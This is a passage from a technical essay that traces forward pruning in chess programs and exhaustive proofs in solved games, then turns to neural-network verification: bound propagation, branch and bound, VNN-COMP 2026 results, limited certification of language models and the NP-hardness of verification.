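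Selective programs had some success against full-width ones. At the first world computer championship, in 1974, the selective program Chaos beat Chess 4.0, but the Moscow group's full-width program Kaissa won all its games, including one against Chaos. Chess 4.6 won the next championship in 1977. In 1980 Chaos, by then one of the few selective programs left, tied for first place with Belle, a full-width program with special-purpose chess hardware. Belle won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge.

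One playoff is weak evidence, and Belle's hardware makes it hard to say how much of the win came from the search method. Chess 4.0 was also a complete rewrite of a program its developers considered a mess, so full-width search wasn't its only improvement. Teams that tried both methods and changed their minds provide better evidence. Blitz's programmers, who had also used selective search, found that the time they saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk. They switched to full-width search when they got access to a Cray supercomputer, and Cray Blitz won the world championship in 1983. A selective program called Awit still tied for second place at that event.

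Shannon underestimated Type A search partly because his calculations left out alpha-beta pruning, which removes most of the work without adding any risk of missing a good move. The early selective programs accepted a serious risk of missing good moves to save a similar amount of work.

### The return of forward pruning

Forward pruning came back around 1990 in a better form, null-move pruning, which runs a small search to decide whether the full one is worth doing. Earlier rules had judged a move by its apparent merit, without searching.

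Null-move pruning assumes that in chess, making a move is always better than doing nothing. Suppose it is White's turn in a position deep in the tree, and White seems to be doing so well that Black would have avoided the position. The program lets White pass, which gives Black two moves in a row, and searches the result to a reduced depth. If White's score is still high enough that Black would have avoided the position (at least beta), the program stops searching it, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well as passing.

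The depth reduction is called R. An ordinary move reduces the remaining depth by one half-move, and the pass reduces it by R + 1. With eight half-moves left, the search after the pass is six half-moves deep if R = 1 and four if R = 3. A larger R saves more time but makes the search more likely to miss a threat that takes several moves to carry out.

The assumption that some legal move is always better than passing can also be false. In positions called zugzwang, every legal move makes the player's position worse. These positions are rare in the middle of a game but fairly common near the end, when a side may have only its king and pawns. Programs therefore switch off null-move pruning in such endgames.

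David-Tabibi and Netanyahu added a check. When the shallow search after a pass suggests abandoning a position, their program first shortens the remaining search by one half-move and continues it with White making real moves. Deeper in that part of the tree, it uses ordinary null-move pruning without the check. If the continued search fails to confirm the high score, the program treats the position as zugzwang and searches it again at the original depth.

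They then measured what each setting missed. One test used 434 positions in which a player can force checkmate in four moves, and the program searched eight half-moves deep. A mate in four takes seven half-moves, so a search that skipped nothing should find every mate. The most cautious setting, R = 1, found 433. The most aggressive, R = 3, found 379, or 431 with the verification step. They counted the positions searched on a separate suite of 138 tactical problems, so the savings and most of the losses were measured on different tests.

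| Setting | Mates in four found, of 434 | Mates in five found, of 353 | Positions searched on the 138 problems, ten half-moves deep | Problems solved, of 138 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 433 | 347 | 11,040,766,367 | 71 |
| R = 2 | 385 | 292 | 1,892,829,685 | 66 |
| R = 3 | 379 | 286 | 862,153,828 | 65 |
| R = 3, verified | 431 | 340 | 1,449,589,289 | 71 |

Going from R = 1 to R = 3 cut the work on the 138 problems by a factor of almost 13, but it raised the number of misses on the mates in four from 1 to 55, about 13% of the positions. Adding verification to R = 3 solved 52 of the 54 extra positions missed, and on the 138 problems it searched about 70% more positions than plain R = 3. At nine half-moves, however, R = 3 with verification solved 60 of the 138 problems, while R = 2 solved 62.

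The aggressive setting probably goes wrong less than 13% of the time in ordinary play, where less depends on finding a single line than in positions with a forced mate. The experimenters also left out positions where either side had only a king and pawns, which removed the most common source of zugzwang. They could count the misses only because the test positions had known answers. In a real game, a program that skips the winning move gets no sign of the mistake.

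Skipping moves still helps programs win, because the time saved goes into deeper search elsewhere. In 100 games between two versions of the same program, the version with verified R = 3 scored 68.5 points against the version with R = 2. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu wrote that forward-pruning programs had won every world computer championship since 1992. They thought Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was probably the last brute-force searcher.

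### AlphaZero and the modern mixture

DeepMind's AlphaZero came later and was the most selective of the famous programs. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The probabilities do the job of Shannon's h and the estimate does the job of his f, but AlphaZero learned both instead of getting them from a programmer.

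Its search, called Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position. At each step it favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good results so far, or have had few visits. Promising moves soon collect most of the visits. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that this seemed strange to researchers who had grown up with minimax. They tried every move because a harmless-looking one might hide a deep attack, whereas the new method deliberately skipped moves. It still worked much better than minimax in the board game Go, where programmers first used it.

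AlphaZero searched 80 thousand chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, the 2016 world-champion program, searched 70 million. Over 100 games at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like", citing Shannon's paper.

The two programs' speeds are hard to compare directly because AlphaZero does far more calculation on each position. It has to run a neural network, and it used four chips designed for that purpose, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. Stockfish was also a selective program rather than a Type A one. The 2016 version used alpha-beta to make safe cuts, then made risky ones with null-move pruning and other rules. It also searched promising lines more deeply than unpromising ones. The match was therefore between two selective programs, but AlphaZero was much more selective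 and better at choosing which lines to search.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, most of today's programs are closer to Type A, with some Type B selectivity. They list every legal move, use alpha-beta to discard whatever they can prove irrelevant, and use rules of thumb to decide how deeply to search each remaining move. A move that looks bad may get a shallow search, whereas Bernstein's program would have ignored it.

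For testing, whether a search skips positions by proof or by guesswork matters more than whether brute force or judgement won. Alpha-beta and null-move pruning both skip enormous numbers of positions. Alpha-beta skips only those that provably can't change the answer, while null-move pruning relies on a guess that they won't. In a tournament, some wrong guesses are acceptable if the deeper search wins more games than the mistakes lose. They aren't acceptable when the goal is to establish that something never happens, because the exception may be among the skipped cases.

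### Solved games

Researchers have used search to prove claims of that kind about whole games. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Strong players had believed this for decades, and the champion Marion Tinsley lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, but nobody could determine from playing records what a perfect opponent would do.

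Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions. The team worked backward from the end of the game to find the result of all 3.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forward from the start until each line reached one of those positions, which took roughly 10<sup>14</sup> more position searches. For the whole proof, they examined fewer than one in a million of the possible positions.

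The proof could be that small because it needs only one good move for one side, together with every reply for the other. Black moves first in checkers and has seven possible opening moves. After one of them, from square 9 to square 13, White has seven replies. The team proved that one reply leads to a draw and the other six each give Black at least a draw, so Black can be sure of a draw with this opening.

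They still had to show that Black can't do better. For each of Black's six other opening moves, they needed just one White reply that prevents a Black win. After five of those replies, Black has only one continuation because captures are mandatory, and after the sixth Black has seven. That makes 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 three-move openings, out of about 300. The team could ignore the rest because they were either duplicates or provably irrelevant.

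Guesses played a large part in finding the proof. The program first assumed that any position scoring above some threshold was a win and any position scoring below the matching negative threshold was a loss. It worked out a proof on those assumptions, then raised the threshold and filled in the positions the assumptions no longer covered. It repeated this until the threshold reached the value of an actual win and no assumptions remained. A bad guess could waste months of computing, but it couldn't make the conclusion false.

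*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) used the same approach on a larger game. Othello, in which players flip each other's discs on an eight-by-eight board, has around 10<sup>28</sup> possible positions. Ten moves into the game there are 2,958,551 different positions, not counting mirror images and rotations. Takizawa had an existing Othello program estimate the result of each, then picked 2,587 whose predicted results, if all correct, would prove the whole game is a draw. The program then proved all 2,587 predictions by searching about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> positions, or roughly one for every 6.6 billion that exist.

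Much of that work went into positions that already looked clearly won or lost. Takizawa points out that no threshold would have made it safe to save computing time by accepting these positions without proof. Some of them also took unexpectedly long to prove. Takizawa suspects that the program's evaluation function makes systematic errors on positions that rarely come up in real games but that a proof still has to cover.

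Both results are "weak" solutions, meaning they give a way to play from the starting position without ever losing, but not the value of every position. If the opponent blunders, Takizawa's program may not take advantage. Both proofs also depend on the software and hardware having worked correctly over very long computations. Schaeffer and colleagues had parts of their proof independently verified, and Takizawa ran most of the calculations on error-correcting memory. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions at between 10<sup>40</sup> and 10<sup>50</sup> and expected chess to stay unsolved for a long time.

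Part of the saving in these proofs has no counterpart in a neural network. A game proof is small partly because the prover may choose any good move for one side and ignore the alternatives. A trained network is like a player whose moves are already fixed, so the prover has no such choice but must still account for every possible input. When the network receives a single input, the search is one half-move deep. The alpha-beta formula with d = 1 gives b + 1 − 1 = b, so even in the best case the search has to check every input. One failure would end the search, but proving that there are none without checking each input requires a sound way to rule out many inputs together. The exhaustive search for hard cases of the sine function did this by replacing long runs of numbers with a polynomial and a proven limit on the error. Branch and bound applies a similar idea to networks by calculating limits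 on the output over a whole region of inputs.

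## How much of a network's behaviour can be proved without trying every input?

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a chosen set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write its task as

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)).

Here f is the network, X is the set of inputs, and ψ is a condition that the output should meet. The property holds if X contains no counterexample, meaning an input whose output fails ψ. Verifiers usually try either to find a counterexample or to show that none exists.

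For an image classifier, the input set X might be all pictures within a small distance of one photograph, and the property ψ might be that "stop sign" gets the highest score. If a pixel can take any real value, X contains infinitely many pictures. A verifier can still cover them all by calculating bounds on the output that hold for every picture in X.

### Bounding the output

The cheapest way to get such limits is interval bound propagation, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant. To find the highest possible sum, the verifier takes the top of the range for every input with a positive weight and the bottom of the range for every input with a negative one. The lowest sum uses the opposite ends. If l and u are the lowest and highest inputs, W<sup>+</sup>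 and W<sup>−</sup> are the positive and negative weights, and b is the constant, the new limits are

l′ = W<sup>+</sup>l + W<sup>−</sup>u + b and u′ = W<sup>+</sup>u + W<sup>−</sup>l + b.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> each lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and let

y<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, z = y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub>.

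The interval method gives a range of [−2, 2] for both y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub>, and therefore [−4, 4] for z. But z can never reach 4, because y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> would both have to be 2, and the first requires x<sub>2</sub> = 1 while the second requires x<sub>2</sub> = −1. The method misses this because it keeps only the two ranges, and not the fact that both depend on x<sub>2</sub>.

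The interval [−4, 4] is wider than the true range of z, but it contains every value z can take. A verifier using intervals can therefore prove that z is at most 5, but it returns "unknown" for the claim that z is at most 3.

The excess width builds up in deep networks. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead of a tighter method for some of a network's internal values. This changed the final bounds by less than 6 in a four-layer network and by as much as 792 in a six-layer one.

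The tighter method, CROWN, uses linear bounds. It works backward from the output and keeps each quantity as an expression in the original inputs for as long as it can. In the example, it substitutes the formulas for y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> and gets z = 2x<sub>1</sub>, because the x<sub>2</sub> terms cancel. It then puts in the range of x<sub>1</sub> and gets the exact answer, [−2, 2].

The verifier can also tighten interval bounds by splitting the region. Suppose it cuts the range of x<sub>2</sub> at zero. When x<sub>2</sub> is in [0, 1], y<sub>1</sub> lies in [−1, 2] and y<sub>2</sub> in [−2, 1], so z lies in [−3, 3]. When x<sub>2</sub> is in [−1, 0], the ranges of y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> swap and z again lies in [−3, 3]. Every input belongs to one of the two halves, so this proves that z is at most 3 for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

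In branch and bound, the verifier bounds the output on a region, and if the bound doesn't settle the question, it splits the region and tries again on each part. Narrower parts give tighter bounds. In this example, splitting the region into parts of width w proves that z is at most 2 + w, so proving a limit of 2.5 takes four parts and proving a limit of 2.01 takes 200. No number of parts will prove the true limit of 2 this way, although linear bounds prove it immediately.

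The choice of split also matters. If the verifier had split the range of x<sub>1</sub> instead, the interval bounds would still have allowed z to reach 4 on the half where x<sub>1</sub> is positive. Verifiers choose their splits by rules of thumb. As with move ordering in alpha-beta, a bad choice wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

### Units that switch on and off

Linear bounds would always be exact if networks only added and multiplied by fixed weights, but most of the networks in this section also have rectified linear units (ReLUs) between the layers that do this. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise.

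Often a ReLU causes no difficulty. If the verifier has already shown that the unit's input is never negative on the region, the unit just passes the input on. If the input is never positive, the output is always 0. The awkward units are those whose input x can lie on either side of zero, somewhere between a negative l and a positive u. For these, CROWN encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines:

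λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The slope λ of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts it for each unit to get the tightest result. The lines loosen the bounds somewhat again, because they allow outputs the unit cannot produce. With l = −2 and u = 2, for example, the upper line allows an output of 1 for an input of 0, though the true output is 0.

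To remove the slack, a verifier can split on the unit itself, treating "input at least 0" and "input at most 0" as separate cases. Within each case the ReLU is exactly linear. Suppose the earlier example has ReLUs in the middle, so that z = ReLU(y<sub>1</sub>) + ReLU(y<sub>2</sub>), and the property is that z is at most 2. Each ReLU lies below the line (y + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives z ≤ x<sub>1</sub> + 2, which can be as large as 3, so the verifier has to split:

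- If y<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0, its unit outputs 0. Then z ≤ (y<sub>2</sub> + 2)/2, which is at most 2, and this case is finished.
- If y<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0, its unit outputs y<sub>1</sub>, and the bound on z is still 3. The verifier splits again, on y<sub>2</sub>. If y<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0, then z = y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub> = 2x<sub>1</sub>, which is at most 2. If y<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0, then z = y<sub>1</sub>, which is also at most 2.

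Two units have four on-off combinations, but the proof needed only three cases because one bound covered two of them. Verifying larger networks depends on this kind of saving. A network with 300 units has 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, combinations, and a verifier can finish only if most units each stay on or stay off throughout the region, or if the bounds settle most cases early. Sometimes neither happens, and there are too many cases to check.

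α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier of recent years, combines these methods. It adjusts the slopes, splits on units, feeds what it learns from each split back into the bounds, and handles thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. (Its Greek letters stand for numbers that it tunes, and have nothing to do with alpha-beta in chess.)

### The aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have been a standard problem for verifiers since 2017. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLUs in six layers, and the system gives whichever of the five advisories has the lowest score. Ten properties describe sensible behaviour. One is, roughly, that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Here X is a range for each of the five inputs, and ψ is a comparison of the scores.

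Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University wrote the properties and built a verifier, Reluplex, to check them. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It gives every ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when repeated corrections don't work. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

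Reluplex took between seconds and days for each check, and some checks never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). This annual contest still includes the aircraft networks. It checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 instances. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per instance.

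Three tools settled all 186 instances, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. One of the three, the French tool PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs. Each counterexample is a specific combination of distance, angles and speeds, so an engineer can examine it and decide how serious it is.

Some of this speed comes from newer hardware. The problems have also been public for years, so developers have had time to tune their tools to them. The organisers list reducing this tuning among their ideas for future contests. The methods matter too, as two weaker entries show.

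SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, so the other 85 seem to need branch and bound or something equally strong.

SobolBox runs the network on sample points spread evenly over the region, searches near the most promising ones for more extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if every output it has seen satisfies it. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox got no aircraft instance wrong, though it left 29 unsettled. On a set of 21 problems about image generators, it was penalised for two wrong answers. The range of outputs a sampler has seen can be too narrow and so miss a counterexample, a mistake a verifier avoids because its bounds can only err by being too wide.

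The 139 proofs cover every combination of readings in the stated ranges, without the rounding step that Jia and Rinard's enumeration needed. Like that enumeration, they concern one advisory at a time, not a whole encounter.

### The frontier in 2026

In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. The entrants voted on which benchmarks to include and the proposers chose how hard to make them, so this figure isn't an estimate of how much of a typical network's behaviour verifiers can settle. The results on individual benchmarks are more informative.

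| Networks | Parameters in each | What each instance asks | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories | 13,000 | Does the advice obey a rule over a range of encounters? | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Does a safety condition hold in every state? | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Does one class cover a whole box of sentence codes? | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
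| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | Does the label survive a small change? | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | Does the label survive a small change? | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | Does the label survive a small change? | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Does the label survive a small change? | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
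| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | Does a second network confirm the requested distance? | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

(All the results in the table are α,β-CROWN's.)

Some properties can be proved even for large networks. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an aircraft network, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties within a total time limit of six hours. Each property is that one photograph keeps its label when certain pixel values change slightly. Some allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 values in the picture. Ladner and colleagues don't state how large the changes are, which makes the result hard to interpret, because almost any network is easy to verify for small enough changes. The proofs cover only 18 small regions of possible inputs and don't establish how VGG16 treats other photographs.

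The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsettled. A vision transformer applies the design behind current language models to pictures. Their designers gave these only two or three layers so that verifiers would have a chance of succeeding, and they label only about 60% of test pictures correctly. Each instance allows every colour value in a small picture to change by one brightness level. The designers had already removed the pictures that a basic linear-bound method could verify easily and those for which an attack found a counterexample, so the 123 proofs are all for pictures deliberately selected to be difficult.

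Transformers are harder to verify because of attention, the step that sets how much each part of the input influences each other part. An ordinary layer multiplies values that depend on the input by fixed weights, but attention multiplies such values by each other, then passes the results through exponentials and a division. Straight lines fit these operations less closely than they fit a ReLU, and the errors add up from layer to layer.

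Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. Ladner and colleagues don't explain its lead, but they warn that this benchmark may not expose a faulty verifier, because the designers had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track, so 123 is the safer figure.

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that verified many instances earlier methods could not. Its bounds were also tighter, and the advantage grew with the depth of the network.

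Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. One classifier in the report labels 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that the label is right and stays right when every colour value changes by up to two levels out of 255. It had not settled another 6.6% after 1,000 seconds each. A similar network trained to withstand changes of eight levels labelled only 57.2% of pictures correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

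Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. In the contest, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none in the main track, although its developers produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. In the long term, the organisers want to require every verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it.

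### Attempts on language models

Nobody has proved a broad safety property of a large language model. Existing proofs cover much narrower claims, mostly about small or specially built models.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that GPT-2's most probable next token stays the same when small amounts of noise disturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts each token of the prompt. They used the 124-million-parameter version, which OpenAI released in 2019. Kimi K3 uses over 800 times as many parameters for each token. They tested 50 inputs at three noise levels and proved the result for 98% of them at the lowest level, 92% at the middle one and 40% at the highest. At the highest level, an attack changed the next token for five inputs, and the other 25 remained undecided. For a larger GPT-2, with 355 million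 parameters, they proved results only about an internal step. In 41% of the cases they checked, the noise couldn't change which token an attention unit in the second layer weighted most heavily.

These regions are very small. According to the researchers' calibration, the two higher noise levels are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one real token for another. The original is therefore the only prompt of its length in a certified region that a user could type. The certificate also covers only one token of the reply.

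The certificate is also not fully a proof, because part of its safety margin is estimated from samples. The method replaces the network near each prompt with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. For GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues estimated part of this allowance from 20 random samples and doubled the estimate to be safe. In earlier drafts they had multiplied it by only 1.5, and an attack changed the token for two inputs the method had certified. Doubling removed both failures, and attacks have found no others.

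Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, got an exact proof by rebuilding the model. The task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani took a network of GPT-2's size and replaced or removed the operations that are hard to reason about, which made it only slightly worse at predicting text. He then replaced some of its attention units with short programs and isolated a circuit, a small part of the network that does the task by itself. The proof shows that this circuit picks the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that no small disturbance at one point inside the network changes its choice. The full set of checks took 67 seconds.

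Running all 1,280 prompts would have established which mark the circuit picks. The proof also covers the disturbances, which can't all be tried because there are infinitely many. It doesn't cover the original model or prompts outside the list, and Somani reports a counterexample among those prompts. It also compares only the two quotation marks, so some other token might score higher than both. The result was hard to extend even to the nearly identical task of closing a bracket, where Somani got an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention units.

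*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) covers a GPT-2-type model that turns the description of a part into a plan, which is a sequence of operations. Because the model samples its output at random, the method calculates a range that must contain the true probability of a bad plan. It does this by mapping some of the sequences the model can produce, with the probability of each step. For example, if the mapped sequences account for 97% of the probability and bad plans make up 2 percentage points of that, the true figure lies between 2% and 5%, because the other 3% might be all good or all bad. Each range applies to one input, and the inputs are structured descriptions rather than free text.

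The sentence classifiers in the VNN-COMP table come closest to an everyday safety question. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other classifies medical queries. The benchmark uses many generated rewordings of a sentence. A language model converts each one into a list of 30 numbers, and the smallest box that contains all these lists becomes the test region. For 418 boxes, α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier assigns the right class to every point, and for 662 it refuted this.

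Proofs and counterexamples are both hard to translate back into language. A proof covers the rewordings in the box, but a user may think of one outside it. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. The proof also covers only the small classifier and does not check the much larger language model that produced the numbers.

### One picture at a time

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed that most work in the field had been about small changes to images. Many of the 2026 benchmarks still concern such changes.

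Such a proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they make up a tiny fraction of the input space. Each picture in the vision-transformer benchmark has 3,072 colour values. If each value can stay the same or move one level up or down, a single picture has up to 3<sup>3072</sup>, or about 10<sup>1466</sup>, variants. There are 256<sup>3072</sup>, or about 10<sup>7398</sup>, possible pictures of that size, so the proof covers about one in 10<sup>5932</sup> of them. A new photograph of the same object, taken from one step to the left, will almost certainly fall outside the region covered and need its own proof.

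Aircraft networks avoid this limit because they have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so a property can cover a whole range of encounters. The safety certificates in the table prove broader properties, which cover every state within the system's bounds. But those systems have only two to six inputs, while pictures and prompts have thousands or more.

### Properties that nobody can write down

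Image properties cover only inputs close to one picture, partly because there is no formula for "a picture of a stop sign" that would let X be the set of all such pictures. Instead, a person labels one photograph, and the verifier's user assumes that the label is also right for every image very near it. That assumption is reasonable when the changes are invisible, but gets weaker as the region grows.

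For language models, ψ is just as hard to define. Contest specifications are mostly inequalities between numbers, such as "this score is higher than that one". "The answer is not harmful" isn't an inequality, and whether an answer is harmful may depend on who asks and why, so a verifier has no exact property to prove.

One way around this is to use a second network to check the first one's output, and prove that the output always passes. In the image-generator benchmark, the generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one large network and checks that the estimate stays close to the request. α,β-CROWN proved this in eight instances and refuted it in twelve. But the eight proofs show only that the two networks are consistent with each other. If the generator drew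 a meaningless blur when asked for a vehicle 20 metres away, the property would still hold as long as the second network estimated about 20 metres. A proof that a language model never produces an answer that a second network classifies as harmful would have the same weakness, because the second network could misclassify a harmful answer.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits, so the order of the steps can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add the terms in the same layer in different orders.

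If the two relevant scores are almost equal, a network can therefore satisfy a property mathematically but violate it when run, or the reverse. In earlier years, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance. In principle, one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers would count as correct.

Under new rules for 2026, the organisers ran every claimed counterexample through one fixed version of the software and required its input to lie exactly within the stated region. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result didn't count against tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't remove the problem, because the reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic and very close cases might turn out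 differently on another machine.

A verifier can account for rounding errors by rounding its own bounds outward at every step and allowing for the network's errors as well. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but they don't say the same of its faster graphics-processor mode. Somani's proof uses exact fractions, so he also ran the actual software on every prompt in the list, which was possible because there were only 1,280. For a region with too many inputs to enumerate, the proof has to either include the rounding errors or show that the correct answer's score leads by more than they could add up to.

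## Is exhaustive verification impossible in principle, or only expensive?

For a network that runs once on each input, exhaustive verification is always possible in principle, but it takes a lot of computation. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2<sup>n</sup> on-off combinations. If linear inequalities describe the region and the property, standard methods can determine whether a given combination contains a counterexample, so a verifier with unlimited time could check them all. How much time a cleverer method could save depends on whether the tester can see the weights and on some unproved conjectures, one of which was shown to be false in October 2026.

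### Yes-or-no tests

Suppose a network fails on exactly one of N inputs, each equally likely to be the one, and the tester learns only whether each tested input passes. Until the tester finds the failure, every answer is "pass", which gives no hint about where to look next. The tester might as well fix the order in advance. The failing input is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so the average number of tests is

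(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2,

or about half of N. Showing that no input fails takes all N tests. If the tester skips even one, a network that fails only on the skipped input would have given exactly the same answers as a network that never fails.

This argument relies on no conjecture and holds however fast computers become, but it does depend on the tester learning little from each test. A lock with a six-digit code takes about 500,000 tries on average if the only feedback is whether it opens. If it also clicks after each correct digit, 60 tries are always enough. Tests of a network often provide similar partial feedback, because the tester can see which changes move a score toward failure and keep them. Knowing the network's structure helps even more. If a tester knows that the output is a straight-line function of one input, two tests, one at each end of the range, give its highest and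 lowest values over infinitely many inputs.

### With the weights in hand

A verifier can read the weights, so the counting argument doesn't apply to it. The known limits on verification come from complexity theory, which compares the difficulty of problems by translating one into another.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a "yes" quickly, given the right evidence. "Quickly" here means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. "Does this network have a counterexample in this region?" belongs to NP because the counterexample is the evidence, and checking it takes one run of the network. A "no" does not, in general, have evidence that can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it quickly. A method that quickly solved every instance of one NP-complete problem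 could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that Katz and colleagues' proof for ReLU networks starts from a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has three parts, such as "A or B or not C".

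Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact version of the translation. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. A plain part such as A has the value of its input, and a negated part such as "not C" has 1 minus the value of its input. If the three parts of a clause have values a, b and c, four ReLUs compute the clause's score:

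⅔[ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓).

A clause scores 0 when all three of its parts are false. One true part gives ⅓ − 0, two give ⅔ − ⅓, and three give 1 − ⅔, so every true clause scores ⅓. The network adds up the scores.

A verifier also has to consider inputs between 0 and 1, which stand for neither true nor false in the puzzle. Setting every input to ½, for example, gives each clause a score of −⅙. Soltanalian proved that rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total, so in-between values can't score higher than the best true-or-false assignment. With m clauses, the output therefore reaches m/3 for some input in the region exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output is always below m/3 for every such network could quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. A puzzle with 400 clauses needs only 1,600 ReLUs,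 all in one layer.

Soltanalian showed that adding a little noise to the exact weights of such networks is not guaranteed to make them easy to verify. This holds at least for normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 in every weight and constant. The simplex method, by contrast, is slow on some specially constructed problems but fast on average once small random errors disturb them.

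The proof uses puzzles that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false whatever values the variables take. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. With 600 clauses, the highest output is 200 for the first kind and at most 180 for the second, so a threshold of 190 leaves a margin of at least 10 on either side. The noise can move the output by only about 5 on average. The margin and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the noise almost never changes the answer, however large the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

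Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification stays NP-complete even for narrow networks, with four inputs and at most four units per layer, provided the number of layers can grow.

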